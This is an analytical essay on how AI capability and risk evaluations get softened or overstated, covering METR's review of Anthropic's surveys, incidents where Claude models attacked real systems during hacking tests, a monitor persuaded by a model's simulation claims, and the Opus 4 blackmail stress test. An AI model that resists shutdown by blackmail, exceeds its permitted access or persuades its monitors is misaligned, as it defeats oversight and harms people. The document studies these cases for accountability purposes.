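The full account gave readers enough detail to question the result, but the summary in the risk report did not. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, who pointed out that only 11 of the 16 had initially given a strong signal and saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect the model to be dangerous, but thought the evidence looked flimsy.

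METR then learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", but even if so, the person had not answered no to the question asked. In its original review, METR had objected that Anthropic counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's corrected wording was that one participant "did not directly answer the question", and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, thought there was a less than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

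The second half of that correction matters more. The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to just under 50%, so fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as fifteen who each saw a 1% chance. In both cases it would be true that none of them "believed" the model met the threshold, but a 40% chance would be alarming. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

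METR also found faults in how Anthropic had run the survey:

- The survey's title named the stricter protection level that the answers might trigger, and its first sentence told staff that it was a main input to the decision on that level. METR thought this could have nudged them towards answers that ruled the level out.
- The table with the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
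- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.
- People are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down by 19%.

Following up with only five of the 16 people would be a problem even if nobody felt any pressure, because it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the other 11 had also misread the question and would have changed their answer to "likely" after a conversation, their mistakes would have gone uncorrected. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

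Anthropic had not decided in advance how many people would have to say yes before the answers counted against the model. It wrote only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" for a model at the threshold, and without a rule nobody can say whether five of 16, nearly a third, is many. The sample was also small, and Anthropic did not choose it at random. Even if 15 people chosen at random all say no, up to 18% of their colleagues could still say yes, at 95% confidence.

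METR judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate but still thought, based on outside evidence, that the conclusion was probably right. It marked its agreement as "Uncertain" for one step in the argument, the claim that a model unable to fully automate AI research must pose little risk of this kind. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously.

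METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the risk report as it stood in April 2026. The updated version assumes two revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make: disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to the description of the improvements. METR dropped both objections from that version before the revisions appeared. It explained this clearly and recommended reading the original.

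Counting the missing answer as a no was an error, and "none believed" was imprecise. There is no sign of deception. Anthropic had published the 11-3-2 split, gave METR the survey questions, and wrote in the system card that its case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model". The survey would have supported this statement: "Eleven of 16 staff said there was less than a 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements. We contacted the other five. Four then agreed, and one never directly answered."

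### Three examples from 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* in June 2025. It mainly criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for rarely explaining why their results, which often looked strong, meant that their models were safe. It also gave examples of tests that underestimated what models could do. Those examples are now out of date, because both the models and the companies' methods have changed.

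**Meta's hacking test.** Meta designed a hacking test and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 5%. CyberSecEval 2, Meta's 2024 paper, concluded that language models still had some way to go on such tasks and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence as they stood. Another team then improved the elicitation, and the score rose to 100%.

Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google's Project Zero repeated the test two months later in *Project Naptime*. They gave the model a debugger, a tool for browsing code and a way to run its own programs, and let it reason at length. The model solved 100% of the tasks at least once in up to 20 attempts. On a harder group of tasks, the top score rose from 24% to 76%.

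Stein-Perlman writes that Meta's reasoning was "totally wrong" but that the model did not actually have dangerous hacking abilities. Glazunov and Brand also warned that solving neat exercises is very different from carrying out real attacks. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been right, even though the test was flawed and its 5% score was poor evidence. The score supported only a narrower claim: "With our prompts and without a debugger, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of this type in our practice programs." It would be just as wrong to report that GPT-4 Turbo "can exploit 100% of software flaws".

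Meta's next version of the test, CyberSecEval 3, added a trial in which 62 volunteers attempted hacking challenges with and without an AI model. By February 2026, Anthropic was giving its models standard hacking tools and up to 30 attempts at each challenge.

**Google DeepMind's research test.** According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a simple success rate, a model that succeeds on 15% of attempts would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85^8).

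Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. The lower one is more relevant if the model gets a single chance, and the higher one if someone can run it several times and easily pick the best result, as researchers often can. Publishing only the 0.15 was imprecise if readers took it for the most the model could do. Writing "The model scored about 0.15 with one attempt per task and about 0.72 with several" would have prevented that misunderstanding.

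Anthropic has changed how many attempts it counts more than once. It once planned to allow ten attempts at its research tasks, because it thought developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. In 2025, Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic was counting only one attempt. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran each of its automated research tests 30 times and usually reported the highest score. Google DeepMind published a separate report on its frontier safety tests with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which had more room to explain such choices than a short model card.

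In its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, "a valid rule-out evaluation", because the test was saturated. According to Stein-Perlman, the next card, for Claude 4, said only that the models were below the threshold on this test and did not mention the earlier warning. The scores may have been accurate, but people who read just the Claude 4 card would not know that Anthropic had already decided not to rely on such a result.

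In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed LAB-Bench among the evidence on Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model it kept under lighter protections. Sonnet 4 scored close to the human level on three of the four tasks and far below it on the fourth. LAB-Bench was one of several items on the list, so the decision to keep the lighter protections didn't depend on it alone. A fair entry would have read: "Sonnet 4 scored below people on all four tasks. We stopped believing this test could rule out dangerous ability after an earlier model saturated it, so we give these scores little weight."

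Anthropic handled the same problem better with its AI research tests that month. It wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that one set of these tests was "no longer useful as rule-out evidence", reported the scores for completeness and said it would stop using that set.

Stein-Perlman's broader conclusion deserves the same scrutiny as the companies' claims. Stein-Perlman calls the post's examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked" and admits that public information does not allow a systematic analysis, but still concludes that models' reported abilities are, overall, "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than their true ones. Selected examples show that large underestimates happen, but not how large underestimates usually are. In one example, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on some research tasks where METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic had warned that the two scores were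 not directly comparable, though Stein-Perlman reasonably wanted to know why.

### Anthropic's search for break-ins during tests

A search for past failures can also lead to an overstated claim. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in its own hacking tests. It searched three times, and the statement "we found no others" meant something different after each search.

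| Search | What Anthropic searched | What it found | What "no others found" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents, in six runs | An AI-run search had recognised no other incidents |
| August | A set of transcripts that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, from January 2026 | The search had found no more in that set; most other records remained unsearched |
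| After the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four incidents | The search had found no others "of similar or worse severity" |

Anthropic began the first search on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and published them on 30 July. It used AI agents to work through so many transcripts quickly. A search of that kind is only as complete as the list of runs that might have had internet access, even though the total of 141,006 made this one look exhaustive.

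The list was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the first search had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone undetected for about seven months. In July, Anthropic had written that the earliest incidents dated to April. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, repeated that date and calculated that the incidents had gone undetected for about three months.

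Anthropic made this error in a hurry and corrected it publicly. It had warned in July that its post reflected its understanding at the time. A more careful statement would have been: "We found three incidents in the 141,006 runs we searched. We are still checking whether other runs had internet access."

For the last search, Anthropic deliberately included much more than hacking tests, such as records from training. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The other 98% were not reviewed, so the result depends on the software having flagged every transcript that mattered.

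This search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like. It could get a better estimate by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Claude might miss incidents in which a model's reasoning is persuasive. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the old incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because that model kept writing that it was in a simulation and its reasoning persuaded the monitor. The last search did catch this incident, but similar reasoning in an unknown transcript might persuade a reviewer too.

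The phrase "of similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases. The four incidents are not the only known break-ins by Claude models. In August, Anthropic described another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

The rate of seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is almost no evidence of how often Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance, because most of the transcripts probably came from work in which nobody had asked it to hack anything. It would be the opposite mistake to write that "Claude hacks real companies" without adding that the testers had told it to attack a target, said that it had no internet access, and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. An accurate summary would be: "We searched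 about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. Software excluded 98% of the transcripts before Claude reviewed the rest, and we may have missed some cases."

### What Claude "believed"

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July, it had written that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The evidence was mostly what the models had written in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

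Anthropic had tested the explanation by restarting the Mythos 5 run from various points and changing the evidence the model saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single outputs from the run without the surrounding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

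Anthropic wrote only that Mythos 5's actions were "consistent with" secretly knowing the truth, and that evidence from the model's internal activity was weak. These experiments therefore do not show that it knew. In July, the data would have supported saying, "Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. We do not yet know whether this explains what it did."

A second July observation also looked weaker after more testing. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. Anthropic described this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It also listed this result among its reasons for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later restarted the run from different points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. The original run supported only a statement like "In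 one run, the model stopped after identifying its target as real. We have not tested how often it would do so."

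## What pushes evaluators to soften or sharpen findings

An evaluator that depends on the company it examines has a reason to soften its findings, and one that depends on public attention has a reason to sharpen them. A motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. Outsiders can rarely test whether someone did, though a team studying pollution auditors in India found a way to do so.

### Who pays the auditor

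Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires a firm to measure its air and water pollution on three visits and report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses or pays its auditor, by randomly assigning 473 factories to the old system or the new one for two years.

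| | Old system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20%, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

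The researchers had the colleges measure the same pollutants at a sample of factories in both groups to find the false readings. Under the old system, many false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than readings far below it. Some auditors probably skipped measurements altogether, because the usual fee didn't cover the cost of taking them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported higher pollution under the new system, so the improvement can't simply be due to more honest firms joining it. Factories under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

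Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory can still bribe an auditor paid from the pool if nobody checks the readings. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor if factories still choose who audits them.

The experiment is strong evidence that this kind of dependence can distort reports, but it doesn't show how much it distorts AI evaluations. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can check a judgment like "the risk is low" that way. METR also takes no cash from the developers it evaluates.

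### Sponsors who control the write-up

Drug research offers broader but weaker evidence. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). Sponsors weren't assigned at random, so the difference may partly reflect companies testing better products. The audits of spin found no clear sign that industry funding increased spin, but sponsors can also influence which comparisons researchers make and which trials they publish.

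Emails showing how a sponsor shaped its reports rarely become public, but many did in lawsuits over the epilepsy drug Neurontin. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) compared internal documents on 20 trials with what the manufacturers, Parke-Davis and later Pfizer, had published. The trials tested the drug for unapproved uses, such as migraine and bipolar disorder. The paper found spin in the reports of eight of the 12 published trials.

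One email exchange about a poster comparing five studies had the subject line "spinning Serpell", a reference to a trial's lead investigator. Two of the studies made the overall picture look bad, and the writer asked how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs".

The company also controlled when results appeared. A marketing manager wrote that the marketing side was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative", referring to a trial in diabetic nerve pain. The company had known the trial's result since at least February 2000, but the result did not appear until January 2003, in a review that pooled five trials and claimed an overall benefit. The full report of another trial without a significant result appeared nearly seven years after the company learned the result.

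The paper discloses that several of its authors had worked for the plaintiffs in these lawsuits. It examines one drug and has no comparison group, so it can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show how the pressure worked. The outside investigators often wanted to publish, but the company's marketing staff strongly influenced the content and date of publication.

### What developers could block

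Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually give outside assessors access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR disclosed several of its own terms in 2026.

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What METR says happened |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the text and could block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone |
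| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk |

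In June, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material. METR still warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to do more, and told them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it let METR publish a harsh verdict on the company's argument. This is evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. But readers never see the reviews that developers veto. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and developers veto three of the critical ones. Readers then see seven reviews, six of them favourable, and each can truthfully include the sentence "The developer did not change our conclusions." Nothing suggests that this has happened to METR. Evaluators could rule it out by announcing each review at the start, as medical researchers register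 trials.

Reviewers who know the developer has a veto may also choose milder words before the developer reads the review, to avoid a fight. This could have happened even if the report states that nobody changed the conclusions during the developer's review.

### The November redactions

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews for the November assessment. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

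Anthropic's reason is plausible, and helping competitors move faster could increase risk. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR on much of the argument. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the full report. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) concedes that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if METR could not have published otherwise, and suggests that the US Congress subpoena the evidence.

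Access to private documents can also reveal where a developer has softened its public wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it omitted a doubt that mattered because two was the threshold. Anthropic could have included the doubt without revealing any secrets by writing "Our best estimate is just under 2, but the true figure could plausibly be higher".

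### Access without a veto

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬 [Akinai], 2026), six METR employees get company equipment, a place to work and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The main exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of the models.

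Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier see only what Anthropic selects and need its approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but they can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. The upper two tiers differ in how much evaluators can see, and METR is in the top one.

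Anthropic can therefore no longer veto METR's findings about risk, but it still has the final say on whether information belongs in a protected category. If Anthropic applied a category too broadly, readers would depend on METR to tell them. The November assessment is not a clean test of these terms, because METR began that work in August and says Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information.

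A developer can also give a reviewer generous access while keeping a veto over the review. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report. According to Akinai, SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's ratings, but Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Readers should know about both the access and the veto before deciding how much weight to give that agreement.

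### Is METR independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, for four main reasons:

- **Social ties.** METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.
- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, meaning free use of their models. It also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
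- **Authority.** Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The first three points are evidence of ties and limits, not of a softened finding. Gyges also suspects that Coefficient Giving and RAND tacitly understood that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof. Gyges published the essay in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in reviews in October and November. Those reviews count against the idea that METR can't criticise Anthropic.

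Gyges has a good reply, though. Accounting rules exclude auditors with close ties to a client even without proof of bias, because outsiders can rarely observe bias. An honest evaluator can still fail such a rule. Gyges's point about authority also holds whether or not METR is biased. METR can publish a warning, but it can't make Anthropic stop anything. A company that compares its evaluators to bank supervisors, as Anthropic has, should make clear that the evaluators lack supervisors' authority.

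### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

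The researchers deny that they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

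Outsiders can't tell whether Korbak's account or OpenAI's is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. "OpenAI fired researchers for talking to METR" presents Korbak's account as fact, and "OpenAI fired researchers for leaking" does the same with the company's.

In their letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may tell evaluators as little as possible. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect. A developer can reduce the risk with a written rule on what staff may share. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague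 working on alignment risks.

### What is documented and what is inferred

Critics often treat the existence of a pressure as proof of its effect. The table separates the two.

| Pressure | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Release deadlines | METR said it needed more time and information to assess Claude Mythos 5 with more confidence | More time would have changed its verdict |
| Dependence on access | Anthropic lets evaluators in voluntarily | Evaluators soften findings to stay welcome |
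| Social ties | METR has disclosed friendships and a shared workplace | These ties have affected a finding |
| Legal liability | OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's June text | Fear of a lawsuit has affected a finding |

A deadline can make results look better even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a red team needs 40 hours on average to find a way to bypass a filter, and is equally likely to succeed in each hour it keeps trying. It has a 22% chance of finding a bypass within 10 hours (1 − e^(−10/40)) and an 86% chance within 80 hours. A developer that allows only 10 hours will usually be able to report that the red team found no bypass.

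The evidence on whether developers restrict access for critical evaluators is mixed. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in each of these reviews. Nobody knows how a developer would treat an evaluator that rated the risk as high when the developer had rated it as low.

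Fear of liability could lead developers to either soften or sharpen their findings. Future plaintiffs could quote a developer that writes "our model can help people build weapons", or one that writes "our model is safe" and turns out to be wrong. The easiest way to avoid both risks is to use vague wording such as "we cannot rule it out", which a court would find hard to call false. Evaluators also worry about legal risk, and Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice.

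### Pressure to sound the alarm

Some critics think safety researchers exaggerate danger because alarming results bring headlines and funding. The dispute grew in July 2025, when researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users or developers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers found many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. The researchers compared the studies to work from the 1970s, when scientists excited by the prospect of talking to apes misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

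David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said the report showed that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". That goes beyond the institute's criticism, which was about methods. A study can lack a control group because the researchers were rushed, inexperienced or looking for publicity, and the missing control group doesn't show which.

In the best-known example, an Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional user's emails that the user planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. Most news coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had tried repeatedly to get this result. When the model found a harmless alternative, such as writing to the chief executive, they changed the scenario to rule it out. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful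 as possible" to educate people about the risks.

Lynch pointed out that nobody had told the model to commit blackmail and that it could have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the team, said they had always made clear that this was a stress test, and that researchers aren't necessarily to blame when others misread their results. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to being grouped with the weaker studies, since the institute had acknowledged that a paper he led had a strong control condition. The institute's researchers had written that not every criticism applied to every paper.

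These replies answer part of the criticism, but a search for the worst behaviour can't show how common that behaviour is. Researchers who know that journalists will shorten their results can put the main condition in the same sentence as the finding: "After we closed off the harmless options in a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an affair. We did not measure how often it would do this in normal use."

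There is little evidence that evaluators exaggerate findings to get funding. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, told Transformer that people in AI safety often talk about using "scary demos" to persuade policymakers and obtain more funding. Mayne considers this a valid tactic but wants people to keep it separate from scientific benchmarks. His remark is evidence that the motive exists, but not that it has distorted a particular result. Nobody has tested whether funding leads to more alarming AI findings the way Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of payment on auditors. The claim that evaluators exaggerate for money therefore has about as much support as the claim that METR softens its findings for its friends.

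Overstated claims are also common outside safety research, so a wish to alarm people can't be their only cause. Mayne and colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations in many fields and found that papers frequently claimed more than their evidence supported.

Other people can sharpen a finding after a careful evaluator has published it, for example by shortening it to "AI progress has doubled" and dropping the caveats. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny adds that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and that a related measure of progress fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR included models from all developers.

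### Which remedies would help

**Pooled payment** has the best evidence, but it was tested in Gujarat only as part of a package that also stopped factories from choosing their auditors. If developers paid into a pool but still chose their evaluators, lenient evaluators would get more work. Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations have the skills, whereas 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat in the first year. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pool with several funders or from government. Akinai reports that neither exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations. A pool would also do little about METR's dependence on access, since METR already takes no cash.

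**Repeat checks** get less attention than payment, but many AI tests are cheap to repeat. If an evaluator misreports five of 50 test results, a second team that repeats ten chosen at random has a 69% chance of repeating at least one of the five. Any bonus based on these checks should reward accuracy, because a bonus for each failure found would encourage evaluators to exaggerate. In Gujarat, auditors' bonuses depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' measurements.

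**Publication rights** address the problem in the Neurontin case most directly. An evaluator that doesn't need approval can publish bad news when it chooses. This right helps less if the developer can redact the reasons for the evaluator's conclusion, so evaluators also need to **disclose redactions**. They should say whether the conclusion depends on the missing evidence and whether they think the redaction was justified. Someone outside both organisations, such as a government institute, would have to read the full text to check that evidence.

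**Recording dissent** takes almost no effort. STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, already calls for developers to describe notable disagreements. A count such as "five of the seven evaluators agreed" gives readers more information than "we concluded". But in a small team, colleagues can easily guess who disagreed, and people who fear being fired may keep quiet. Evaluators could collect dissents from a developer's staff and publish them without names.

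**Audits required by law** would address Gyges's objection that a developer can end a voluntary arrangement. But a legal duty alone is not enough. In Gujarat, the law already required audits, and a factory that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Even so, nearly a third of the readings checked under the old system were falsely reported as within the limit. Brundage and colleagues propose an official body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from choosing an auditor for leniency, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A law that requires AI audits should also specify who chooses the auditor and who repeats a sample of the tests.
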